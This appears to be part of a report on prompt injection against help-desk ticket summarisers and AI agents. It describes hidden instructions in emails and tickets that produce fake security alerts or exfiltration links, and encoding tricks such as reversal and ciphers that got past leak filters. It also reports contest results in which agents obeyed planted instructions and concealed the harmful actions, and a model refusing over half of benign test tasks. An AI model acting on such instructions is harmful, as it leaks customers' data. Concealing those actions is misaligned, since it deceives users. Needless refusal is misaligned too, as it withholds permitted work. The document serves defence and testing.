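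These ticket examples are extrapolated from the email tests. In the last two, the model has no tools, but confidential data still leaks because the employee reading the summary does have them. Staff are safer if the help desk shows identity checks and approvals from its own records beside the summary, or if the model can only fill in fixed fields that can't contain claims about those checks and approvals.

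Criminals have also started to write instructions for AI. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes a fraud campaign that the email security company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The senders wrote mainly to financial controllers and demanded about $88,000 for invoices that appeared to come from a cybersecurity company. The emails contained forged reply chains and an invisible instruction for AI agents that summarise or act on email. The senders had also encoded the instruction in special characters, so making the hidden text visible would not have been enough to read it.

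In the same month, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails written to manipulate both people and their AI assistants. The emails show that attackers consider the method worth trying, but not that it worked on any summariser.

### Links and warnings inside the company's own tool

An attacker may also want an employee to click a link. *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, from the identity security company Permiso, describes tests in which Microsoft 365 Copilot summarised an email and then added a security alert written by the sender. The alert warned of a sign-in from an unknown device and included a link for securing the account. The instruction to add it was at the end of the email, where a sender can hide it with ordinary formatting.

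How often this worked depended on where the employee asked for the summary. Outlook's Summarize button refused an obvious attempt, but it sometimes reproduced part of the planted text when the emails were longer and more natural. The Copilot chat pane beside the email was usually less susceptible, although it too followed the planted instructions in some email programs. Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat service, was the most likely to add the attacker's text. Permiso gives no success rates, so this ranking is rough. The differences matter in practice because an employee who gets a refusal in Outlook may try again in Teams.

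Permiso reported the flaw on 23 January 2026. Microsoft reproduced it within five days, completed its fixes on 11 March and disclosed it the next day as CVE-2026-26133. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) lists a severity of 7.1 out of 10 and no known exploitation. According to GCVE (2026), a public database of software flaws, the affected products include older versions of the Copilot app for Android, so anyone who still has one should update it.

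The severity score rates the possible loss of confidential data as high and the possible alteration of data as low. In one of Permiso's tests, Copilot looked up the employee's recent Teams messages and put content from them into the attacker's link, so clicking the link could send that content out. A summariser limited to one ticket cannot look up other messages, but it could still show the false alert, which the score rates as the smaller harm. That rating may be too low for a help desk, because a stolen staff password could open every customer's tickets.

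Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, published on 29 May 2026, reports much the same problem with web pages. Permiso added a planted instruction to a project page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used Firefox's option to have ChatGPT summarise the page. ChatGPT summarised the project correctly, then told the user that someone had added a new device to the account and gave a working link to a site Permiso had chosen. The attack also worked from an ordinary web page that Permiso had made.

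In another version, the answer displayed a QR code. An employee who scans it opens the attacker's site on a phone, where the company's desktop link filters don't apply. The QR code image loaded automatically, as in the Salesforce cases, but here the request revealed only details such as the time and the user's IP address and browser.

OpenAI's response was less clear than Microsoft's. Permiso filed a report through Bugcrowd on 29 April and heard the next day that the problem could not be reproduced. It sent fuller instructions on 1 May. That report first received the status "not applicable" and later "duplicate", which means somebody had already reported the issue. OpenAI therefore probably knew about it, but neither Permiso nor The Hacker News (2026) mentions a fix.

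Both of Permiso's findings are demonstrations, and they concern summaries of emails, messages and web pages, not tickets. In July 2025, TechSpot had already described hidden text that could steer the email summaries of Google's Gemini. A ticket summariser's exposure to the same weakness depends largely on whether it shows web addresses as plain text or turns them into links. If it turns them into links, an employee can click a planted one as easily as in Copilot.

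Permiso researcher Andi Ahmeti says in eSecurity Planet's *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* that people have learned to distrust suspicious emails but that this scepticism "does not transfer to AI-generated summaries". Permiso did not test this with users. The claim is still plausible for support staff, who expect strange requests from customers and have little reason to expect them from their own software.

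Removing all web addresses and images from summaries does not remove the false warning. An attacker could replace the link with a phone number, or add an instruction for the employee to send the customer a login code. Companies should therefore make clear on screen that the summary contains customers' claims, and should never put genuine security alerts in it.

### One summary for two audiences

A summary can also leak data when it is accurate. Take an invented ticket with one staff note:

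| Part | Who may read it | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Customer and staff | My router has failed twice since March. I want my money back. |
| Reply | Customer and staff | Sorry about this. We will answer by Friday. |
| Staff note | Staff only | Known fault. We announce the recall on 14 May. Offer £60 credit first, then the full £180 if refused. |

A good summary might read, "The customer's router has failed twice since March, and they want a refund. The model has a known fault, and the recall becomes public on 14 May. Offer £60 credit first, then the full £180."

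This is a good summary for a colleague taking over the ticket, because it gives the next step and reveals nothing the colleague could not read in the note. But if the help desk also shows it on the customer's page, under "Your request", the customer learns of the recall before it is announced and has good reason to refuse the £60. This happens without any attack on the system, even though the model summarised well both times.

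The leak happens because the staff-only setting on a note does not apply to a summary made from it unless a developer arranges this. Even a careful company can make this mistake. One team includes notes in the staff summary and stores it in a ticket field. Months later, another team inserts that field into a new email template for closed tickets, because "summary" sounds suitable for a customer.

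A planted instruction can expose more of the staff notes. For example, a customer's message might ask the summariser to quote them all in full. If only staff can read the summary, this makes it longer but reveals nothing to the customer. But a customer who can read the summary can use it to get the notes, see at once whether the wording worked, and try again if it didn't.

The company could tell the model to leave notes out of summaries for customers, but that relies on the model following the company's instructions over the customer's. A filter that searches the summary for sentences from the notes is also unreliable, because the customer can ask for a translation or a paraphrase. The customer could also ask for the summary to begin with one word if the notes mention a recall and another if they don't. This would reveal whether the notes mention a recall without including any of their text.

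The software should determine who will read a summary before it gives the model any text. It can generate the customer's summary from public comments alone and the staff summary from the whole ticket, then store them in separate fields with separate access settings. The model cannot reveal staff notes that are not in its context, however the customer words the request.

This separation does not protect the operator's rules, because the model needs them for both versions. A line such as "mark refunds under £200 as automatic" would help a customer who wants to avoid a check. People extracted Bing Chat's rules in 2023, and a summary that the customer can read offers a similar opportunity. The simplest precaution is to write the rules as if customers will read them, and to keep passwords and internal limits in ordinary software.

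### Stored summaries that another model reads

When a help desk stores summaries in a ticket field, as Zendesk does, a second model may read that field instead of the full thread, because a hundred words take less processing than a hundred messages. The customer's text can then influence the second model through the summary, even though that model never sees the original message.

Suppose a customer plants a sentence in a ticket saying that staff have confirmed a new email address for the account, and asks the summariser to include it. The summariser does so, but has no tools to change the address itself. The next day, an agent that can update customer records reads the summary, changes the address and sends the account's documents there. The company had taken the tools away from the model that reads customers' messages, but the planted sentence reached a model with tools through the stored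 summary.

A command planted in a ticket works only if the summariser copies it into the summary and the agent reading the summary then follows it. If the summariser copied the command in one attempt out of five, and the agent then followed it in one out of three, the attack would work about once in 15 attempts. A false fact only has to be copied, because an agent that trusts the summary will act on it while still following its own instructions. The agent may be more likely to follow a command in the summary than one in the ticket, because the summary is an internal field in the summariser's wording and lacks the trust flags on the customer's comment.

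This example is hypothetical, but Forcepoint reports a working proof of concept for a related attack, in which a false memory planted in an AI system persists. A ticket summary normally has a narrower reach than a memory because it affects only the programs that open that ticket. However, one customer's planted text could affect how other customers' requests are handled if the help desk fetches summaries of similar cases as background for new tickets, or if a model turns a week of summaries into a help article.

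Stored copies also make cleanup harder. Deleting the customer's message leaves the summary in place until someone refreshes it, and a refresh does not correct an article or report that another model has already made from the old summary. The help desk therefore has to record which texts went into each summary, so that staff can find and replace everything derived from a bad message.

Software can use the same record to limit what the second model may do. If a customer's message went into a summary, software can treat the summary as the customer's text, even though it is stored in an internal field. Under the rule David C endorses, an agent reading the summary would then have no more access than that customer. It could not change the account's email address based only on a claim in the summary that staff confirmed a new one.

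## How often AI models obey planted instructions

The odds used above for a copied command, one in five and one in three, are only illustrations. AppOmni and Cato published no success rates for their demonstrations. Measured rates come mainly from researchers' experiments, tests that AI developers publish with new models, and a public contest held by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems.

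### The Gray Swan contest

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions that would make 13 AI models act against their users, and succeeded 8,648 times.

Each attempt took place in one of 41 scenarios, in which a model was partway through an ordinary job such as sorting email or reviewing code. The participant wrote text for one fixed place that an outsider could plausibly control, and the model then took its next turn. In one scenario, the user had asked about urgent emails, and the participant tried to make the model mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its answer.

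In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two tests to count as a success. A program compared the model's actions with the harmful action the attacker wanted. A second AI model then scored the final answer to the user on up to three criteria, and each score had to be above 7 out of 10. One criterion was always concealment, meaning the answer gave the user no sign of the planted instruction or the harmful action. Nine scenarios used only one of the two tests.

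The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates cover 37 scenarios and exclude four from an opening round. Participants found at least one working attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios, and on Opus 4.5 in 13. Across all models, 4.8% of attempts succeeded in the scenarios closest to a help desk, in which agents worked through tools, compared with 2.5% in coding scenarios.

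These rates are too low for judging the risk of leaks, because the contest counts an attack as successful only if the agent also hides it from the user. If an agent emails a customer list to an attacker and then tells the user, the contest counts the attack as failed, even though the attacker has the list. Opus 4.5 hid the harmful action well enough in only about a quarter of the cases where it carried one out, so its rate for the action alone was roughly 2%, four times the published figure.

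Anthropic proposed the contest, and its models did best in it. Gray Swan gave the models random names that differed from one participant to the next, so participants did not know which model they were attacking, and Anthropic's involvement is therefore not a reason to suspect the result.

A company can't judge from a model's general ability how well it resists planted instructions, because more capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had similar scores on a hard science test, but Kimi's attack success rate was 4.8%, just over half of Gemini's.

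### Why a contest rate is not a rate per ticket

The contest gave attackers advantages they would not have against a help desk. Participants saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action to ask for. They could watch the model's response and try again, while someone who files a ticket may never see the summary. Gray Swan also asked vendors to turn off any detectors that normally protect their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the results an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn.

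The main difference is that every attempt in the contest contained a planted instruction, while almost no tickets do. The hypothetical help desk gets 300 tickets a day, and one in 30,000 contains such an instruction, so it would receive three or four of them a year. If each had a 0.5% chance of working, the company could expect about one leak every 55 years.

That average is less reassuring if attackers try more than once. Suppose an attacker sends the same help desk 100 planted tickets in a week, each with a 0.5% chance of working. The chance that all 100 fail is 0.995^100, or about 61%, so the attacker has about a 39% chance of at least one success. For *n* attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.005)^n.

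| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at 0.5% each | At 8.5% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 59% |
| 100 | 39% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99% | Practically certain |

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, like rolls of a die, but a model tends to treat similar text in a similar way. A wording that has failed ten times will probably fail again, and some setups resist nearly every wording.

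The contest shows this clustering. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, an average of 324 per scenario. If each attempt had independently had a 0.5% chance of success, about 30 of the 37 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 13 did. Uneven effort may explain part of the gap, since participants could choose which scenarios to attack.

According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic describes its tests of the model, an attack on the model while it operated a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. The chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, a level it would have passed by the eighth if the attempts had been independent. With safeguards, the chance after 200 attempts was 57.1%. The environment mattered more than the number of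 attempts, since all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards.

Attackers can also succeed more often than the formula predicts. Once an attack on a Claude or GPT model had succeeded in the contest, it succeeded again in at least half of the reruns. An attacker with access to the same help desk software could test attacks on a private copy until one works, then send the victim only that one. The first planted ticket sent to the victim would then have a far higher than 0.5% chance of succeeding.

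An attack developed on one model can also work on another. Gray Swan reran a sample of the successful attacks on all the models, and those that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A group of 63 nearly identical texts worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so an attacker may not need to write a new one.

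### Newer models and figures that do not compare

The models in the contest date from 2025, and newer ones resist planted instructions better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that the model withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's own tests, up from 96.23%. OpenAI also had Gray Swan test the model with 1,810 attacks selected from its contests in 2026. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In June, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

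By coincidence, GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% matches Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate in the contest, but the two figures measure different things:

| Model | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | Share of all contest attempts, including clumsy ones, that succeeded and usually had to stay hidden |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, using attacks selected from contests |
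| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | Failures per query in OpenAI's own indirect tests |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | Chance of at least one success in 200 attempts on a graphical interface, without safeguards |

GPT-6 Astra is very probably much more resistant than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although their rates are the same, because its test was harder. Gemini's rate, in the first row, includes contest participants' clumsy first tries, which lower it. Astra's rate, in the second row, comes from selected attacks with 15 attempts allowed, both of which raise it. The size of the difference in resistance can't be calculated from these figures.

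Safeguards further complicate the comparison. Detectors were off in the contest, but Gray Swan tested a version of GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on. Model names can also be ambiguous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards.

Developers also report direct and indirect attacks separately, so a buyer might look at the wrong figure. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attacker wrote to it directly, but failed more often when the attack arrived through tools and outside content. An instruction planted in a ticket that an employee asks a model to summarise is an indirect attack.

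OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, with its own *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), so September's figures may not describe the model a help desk now uses. The figures also don't indicate how Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 would behave. A company choosing between these models would learn more by testing each on the same tickets containing planted instructions, with the tools and safeguards it plans to use.

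### Training a model to rank instructions

Much of the improvement comes from training models to follow a ranking of instructions, such as OpenAI's Chain of Command. A model learns the ranking from examples, in roughly these steps:

1. The developer gives the model a task and some material to read, with an instruction in the material that conflicts with the task.
2. The model produces several responses.
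3. A grader gives high scores to responses that complete the task and ignore the planted instruction, and low scores to those that obey it.
4. The training process adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

The examples also need to include harmless material. Otherwise, the model may learn to refuse anything that looks like a request, which would make it useless for summarising tickets.

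A fixed set of example attacks soon becomes too easy, so OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to produce new ones for the model to train against. OpenAI says it continued to scale up this method, called adversarial training, for GPT-6 Astra.

However, GPT-Red also supplies the attacks for OpenAI's internal tests, so a model may do well partly because it has learned how GPT-Red attacks. On those tests, the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a drop of about 94%. On Gray Swan's attacks, which people had devised in contests, the chance that an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts fell by about two thirds. Both improvements are large, but the smaller one is probably a better guide to how well a model would resist attackers whom OpenAI did not train it against.

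Training against one kind of attack may do little against another. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested SecAlign, a version of Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model with extra training against injections. The ordinary model obeyed a crude planted instruction in all 20 trials, and SecAlign in none. But when the planted text presented the leak of a secret as a routine technical step, SecAlign leaked it in 32.5% of trials. The ordinary model leaked it in 21.2%, a difference that may be due to chance, since the researchers ran each condition only once. SecAlign's training did not cover agents with tools, so the test was harder than its developers had planned for. But many companies would also give a model tools that its safety training had not covered.

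Ranking instructions also does nothing about false facts, such as those in Gibney's forged messages, because a false fact is not an instruction.

### Written confidentiality rules

A company that uses someone else's model can't easily retrain it, but can add a rule such as "never reveal internal notes" to the operator's text. Rahman and Kim's August 2026 study shows that such a rule can work perfectly or hardly at all, depending on a few words.

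One experiment tested six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Each model received a fake login token and was told not to reveal it or send it anywhere except to one trusted site. It was then asked to summarise a web page containing a planted instruction. No real data could leak, because the tools only recorded what the model tried to do. All six models first appeared in 2023 or 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

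GPT-4o resisted ten kinds of obvious attack, including hidden text and fake policy notices, in every trial. The researchers then reworded the request so that the token looked like a required part of an ordinary message, or the attacker's site looked like the trusted one. With these changes, GPT-4o leaked the token in 40% of trials overall and in every trial for two of the wordings. Rewording raised the rate sharply for five of the six models. The sixth, Mistral, already leaked the token often when the attack was obvious.

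The wording of the confidentiality rule mattered as much as the wording of the attack:

| Rule given to GPT-4o | Leaks with reworded attacks |
|---|---|
| No confidentiality rule | 38.1% |
| Ordinary rule against disclosing the token | 31.9% |
| List of forbidden actions, plus a ban on passing on the token "in any form" | 0% (0 of 120 trials) |
| List of forbidden actions without "in any form" | 48.8% (39 of 80) |

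The ordinary rule made almost no difference. Two runs of the same setup gave 31.9% and 40%, so the gap between the first two rows could be chance. The broad ban worked, but without the catch-all phrase, its list was no better than the ordinary rule. GPT-4o seems not to have treated putting a secret in a message as a technical field as disclosing it.

GPT-4o did not leak the token when the planted text described it as a credential. Simakov had found that Cursor similarly refused to search for access keys until the ticket gave them a harmless name. In both cases the model's response depended on what the secret was called, which the attacker controls.

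Finding an effective pretext takes some work. Rahman and Kim wrote 13 new pages around other pretexts, and none of them worked in 130 trials. But once they had a pretext that worked, new versions were easy to produce. A randomly chosen rewording of one of the strongest attacks succeeded 52% of the time. Trying two different rewordings raised the chance of success to 82%, and trying three raised it to 96%. Changing the wording after a failure therefore did better than independent attempts at 52% each, which would have given 77% and 89%.

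Operators should still use a broad rule, because it takes no extra effort. It suits a password, which never belongs in a summary. It is harder to apply to staff notes, because a summary for colleagues has to pass on what the notes contain. Once the rule allows that, the model has to judge which uses are legitimate, and a planted instruction can again present a leak as a legitimate use.

### Detectors

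A detector checks text for planted instructions separately from the model that does the main task. It may be a small classifier trained on examples or a second language model asked only whether the text contains planted instructions. The software can run the detector on a ticket before the summariser reads it, or on an agent's output before anything leaves the company, and then block or flag anything suspicious.

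Checking a page for planted instructions separately from summarising it can help a great deal. Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o mini only whether a page contained an instruction to disclose, log, sign, encode or transmit a secret. It caught all 80 reworded attacks and raised no false alarms on clean pages. When the same model was summarising, it had leaked the secret token in 62.5% of trials.

The researchers acknowledge that this is a best case, because they had told the detector what to look for. A help desk would have to describe every kind of harm it worries about, including false claims about refunds and identity checks. The clean pages were also easier to classify than tickets, which are full of genuine requests. A customer who writes "please send me everything you have on my account" may be making an ordinary request under data protection law.

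When attacks are rare, false alarms easily outnumber them. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of tickets, the hypothetical help desk would get three false alarms a day, or about 300 for every real planted instruction. Staff would soon start ignoring the warnings. A company might reduce the number of alerts by scanning only tickets that an AI agent with tools will process, or by having the software block the agent from using those tools on flagged tickets instead of alerting someone.

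Attackers can also design text to get past a detector. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during Costello's test and did not stop the attack. Rahman and Kim tried to get past their own filter, which searched outgoing messages for the token. A request to write the token backwards succeeded in every trial. After they improved the filter to undo reversal and several common encodings, it stopped all of those, but a simple letter-substitution cipher that they had not prepared it for got through every time.

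This is a small example of adaptive testing, in which testers know about a defence and keep changing the attack until it works. Defences usually look much weaker under such tests than against a fixed list of attacks. Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Nasr and others, who got past defences whose reported attack success rates had been 0%. A score of zero on a fixed list is still useful, since it shows that a defence stops known attacks and many attackers will copy those, but it does not show how the defence would fare against someone who studies it.

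Several imperfect layers of defence can be hard to get through when combined. Rahman and Kim also tried some of their pages on the ChatGPT product, using their own account and a fake secret, and none of 48 valid trials leaked it. GPT-4o had leaked its token in every trial with two of the same pretexts. OpenAI may have added a detector, stricter rules or a different model, but the researchers could not tell which. With only 48 trials, the true leak rate could be as high as 7%. Still, the result shows that a finished product can be far safer than tests of an older model alone suggest. A company that builds its own summariser on a bare model does not get the product's extra protection and would have to add its own.

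### How often real attackers try

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (April 2026), Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang searched 1.2 billion addresses on the public web for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of planted instructions, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. They reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles. About eight pages in every million contained a planted instruction. Including results from two other search services, they confirmed 15,387 instances.

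Most of these instructions came from the owners of the websites, many of whom wanted to disrupt AI programs that copy their pages, to forbid the copying, or to find out whether a visitor was a bot. The most common instruction was to return random numbers. Only 13 sought confidential data, of which nine asked for the operator's rules and four for other secrets. The researchers judged from the wording that these 13 were aimed mainly at customer support agents.

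In 5,200 trials, 13 models summarised web pages that contained planted instructions. The models obeyed the instructions in up to 8% of trials, with the highest rates among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, such as the markup that separates headings from comments, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Marking who wrote each comment in a ticket transcript, and where it begins and ends, might similarly help, though an attacker could still imitate another role.

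The 13 attempts at data theft are a minimum, and a poor guide to how often such attempts reach help desks. A search for stock phrases misses planted text that reads like a routine technical requirement, the kind that worked best on GPT-4o. Tickets are also private, so a search of the web cannot count the planted instructions in them. Comments and other posts by users, the closest public equivalent to tickets, accounted for only 220 of the 12,075 instances in the main search. But someone who wants to steal customer data has more reason to write to a company's help desk than to comment on a web page, because an AI with access to that data may never read the comment.

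A company could measure how often its tickets contain planted instructions by running a detector over old tickets and having someone read the ones it flags. This would miss the best-disguised attacks, but it would give the company a count to use instead of a guess such as one ticket in 30,000.

The fraudulent emails that Sublime Security and Barracuda reported in October 2026 are stronger evidence of criminal intent than anything in the web study. Many help desks turn every email to the support address into a ticket, so they may receive messages like these even if the senders don't know that ticket summarisers exist.

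## Keeping the model that reads tickets away from tools and other data

Training and detectors make a model less likely to obey a planted instruction. Developers can also assume that the model will sometimes obey, and build the surrounding software so that the attacker gains little when it does. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this.

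Researchers at ETH Zurich, Google, IBM and elsewhere argue that once a model has read text from outsiders, that text must not be able to trigger any action that harms the system or its surroundings. The model's output also should not carry data out in a link or steer another model later. The researchers doubt that an agent built for arbitrary tasks can offer reliable guarantees while it runs on the current kind of language model, so each of their design patterns restricts what the agent can do.

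### Removing tools before the model reads

The simplest way to follow the principle is to take away the agent's tools. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) used a computer proof checker to show when this prevents leaks. In one example, an agent looks up Alice's account number, reads an email and shows her a summary. If the agent can also open web pages, the email's sender can plant an instruction to open a web address that contains the account number. If the software withdraws the web tool when the agent opens the email, the model can still attempt the call, but the software refuses it.

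If, by the time the model first reads outside text, the software has permanently removed every tool a planted instruction could call, the instruction cannot make the agent reveal more than it would have by doing its task properly. This result holds whatever the instruction says, but the proof assumes that each instruction triggers a single tool call and that the moment the model obeys does not depend on the secrets it holds.

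The order in which an agent gets data and loses tools matters. If it reads a ticket, then looks up the customer's payment details, and only then loses access to its email tool, the model can email the details out before that access ends.

An agent without an email tool can't answer the ticket it has read. The company could let the agent keep the tool and require human approval, but Dongol shows that this can fail. If an employee approves one use of the email tool rather than a particular message, the model can use that approval to send a different message first. The approval should therefore apply only to the exact text and recipient that the employee saw.

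### Fixed actions and fixed plans

The six patterns try to keep more of the agent's usefulness. In the action-selector pattern, the model only chooses from a list of actions prepared by a developer, and never sees the results. A help desk could use it to send each new ticket to one of eight queues, such as billing or deliveries. If a customer plants an instruction to email out other people's invoices, the model can't carry it out because that action isn't on the list. The customer may still get the ticket into the wrong queue, perhaps to have it answered sooner.

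A model that can only pick from a list of actions is very safe, but it cannot write a summary. It also has no suitable action for a request that the developer didn't foresee.

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model fixes its list of steps before it reads any outside text. If an employee asks for a summary of ticket 5120 to be emailed to the shift manager, the model plans to read that ticket, summarise it and email the manager. Nothing the customer wrote in the ticket can then add a step, such as a search for other customers' invoices.

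The customer's text can still change what goes into the planned steps. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a planted calendar entry cannot make an assistant send an extra email, but it can change the email the user asked for. This is more dangerous when the plan contains risky steps. If an employee asks for help resolving a ticket, the plan may well include searching similar tickets and replying to the customer, which are the only two steps Cato's attack needed.

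A fixed plan also prevents the agent from reacting to what it reads. If the ticket mentions an error log that would explain the fault, the agent can't fetch the log unless the plan already included that step.

### Isolated readers

Suppose a support manager wants to know how many of last week's tickets were about late deliveries. In the map-reduce pattern, the software gives each ticket to a separate copy of the model, which has no tools and may answer only yes or no. Ordinary code then counts the yes answers. A planted instruction can change the answer for its own ticket, which the customer could also do by complaining about a late delivery, but it cannot affect how the model reads anyone else's ticket.

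A second model can write a report from the answers, but only if ordinary code first checks that each answer is a number or takes some other form that can't contain an instruction. The manager has to choose the question in advance, and the report will lack any detail that doesn't fit the permitted answers.

The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in April 2023, allows more varied work by dividing it between two models. One model has the tools but never reads outsiders' text, which goes instead to a second model that has no tools. Ordinary software, called the orchestrator, passes values between them.

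For example, an employee might ask an agent to send a replacement router to the address in a ticket:

1. The model with the tools asks the reading model to find the address.
2. The reading model returns it, and the orchestrator stores it under a name such as `ADDRESS`.
3. The model with the tools calls the shipping tool with `ADDRESS`, without seeing what it contains.
4. The orchestrator fills in the real address and runs the call.

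If the reading model returns a planted instruction instead of an address, the shipping tool receives a nonsensical address and the model with the tools never reads the instruction. But the reading model might return an attacker's address, and the router would be shipped there. The design protects the choice of tools, but the values passed to them can still be wrong.

Even without tools, the reading model can leak any data the company gives it, such as staff notes, if its answer ends up in the other model's reply. The company therefore also has to keep other people's data out of the reading model's context.

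The main drawback is that the model in charge of the work has to plan around values from the ticket that it can't read. This is harder for the model and more work for the developer.

### Removing text after use

Context minimisation deletes outside text once the model has used it. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot where a parcel is and adds an instruction to promise £100 in compensation. The model turns the question into a database lookup. The software then removes the customer's message, including the instruction, and the model writes its reply from the delivery record alone.

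The message can still influence the lookup, so the database has to limit the search to that customer's orders. The model may also repeat an instruction when it restates the request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss this problem for a medical chatbot, and suggest either deleting the restatement too or restricting it to fixed fields without free text. The reply then becomes less helpful, because the model no longer has the customer's description of the problem.

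Planted instructions seem to do more harm the longer they stay in the model's context. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, planted instructions at different points in tasks that took four tool calls. The attack success rate was 60.5% when the instruction arrived with the first result, 15.4% with the second and 5.9% with the third. An early instruction is present for every later decision, so it has more chances to work.

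This pattern is of limited use to a ticket summariser, which needs the customer's text to write the summary. The software can delete the text afterwards so that a later task starts with an empty context.

### The paper's own customer-service case

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their patterns to ten imagined products, including a furniture retailer's support chatbot that can answer questions about products and opening hours, file returns, cancel orders and schedule installations. They recommend having customers log in before the chatbot acts for them, or blocking access to everyone else's data during the conversation.

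With other customers' data out of reach, two risks remain. An attacker might trick a customer into pasting in text that makes the chatbot send out the customer's own data through a link or image. Or a customer might get the chatbot to say something ridiculous and post a screenshot. The researchers consider three designs:

- **A topic filter.** A classifier decides whether the message is about furniture. It gives one answer for the whole message, so an attacker can get a request through by adding a question about sofas.
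- **A list of permitted requests.** The software compares the message with requests that ordinary customers might make, and carries out the closest one if it is similar enough. It will turn away some reasonable customers whose requests nobody thought of. An attacker may trigger the wrong entry, but every entry should be safe to run.
- **Context minimisation.** If a model has to format the result, the software first removes the customer's message.

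The list of permitted requests is the strongest of these for a chatbot whose customers mostly want the same few things. But that chatbot is an easier case than a system that summarises tickets for staff. It works only with the customer's own data, and the researchers assume that the material it looks up was written inside the company, so they leave out product reviews. A help desk that fetches old tickets as background would break that assumption, because customers wrote those too.

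### CaMeL: tracking where data came from

In the remaining pattern, code-then-execute, the model writes a complete program before it reads any outside text. For the summary of ticket 5120, the program could be this short:

```
ticket = read_ticket(5120)
summary = reader("Summarise in three sentences", ticket)
send_email(shift_manager, summary)
```

Here `reader` is a model without tools. A program is more flexible than a simple list because it can include conditions and repeated steps. Nothing in the ticket can add a line to the program, but the customer can still influence the summary that the last line sends.

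Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) built a system called CaMeL that adds a check on the data itself. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on this system, describes its design. A model with no access to outside text writes the program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls. It tags each value with its source, and values computed from others inherit their tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against rules the company has written.

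*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes one such rule, which blocks an email containing private data if the recipient has no right to read it. A similar rule for ticket replies could have stopped Cato's leak even if the plan had included both the search and the reply. The text of other customers' tickets would be tagged as readable only by staff, and the interpreter would not post it where an outsider could see it. But someone at the company has to write the rule and correctly mark who may read each record.

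AgentDojo, a common test for such systems, has 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts, with planted instructions in the material the agent reads. Wen and colleagues ran CaMeL on it. Peters-Gill and colleagues used a version in which several specialised agents share the work. They set no rules on data, so their results show the effect of the fixed program alone.

| Model | Measured by | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Attack success rate without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
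|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Wen and colleagues | 63.5% | 30.0% | 30.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Peters-Gill and colleagues | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Peters-Gill and colleagues | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Peters-Gill and colleagues | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Peters-Gill and colleagues | 91.1% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 0% |

The completion figures for Fable 5 cover only the 45 tasks it did not refuse. It refused the other 52 even when there was no attack, possibly because it associated the test's setting with prompt injection.

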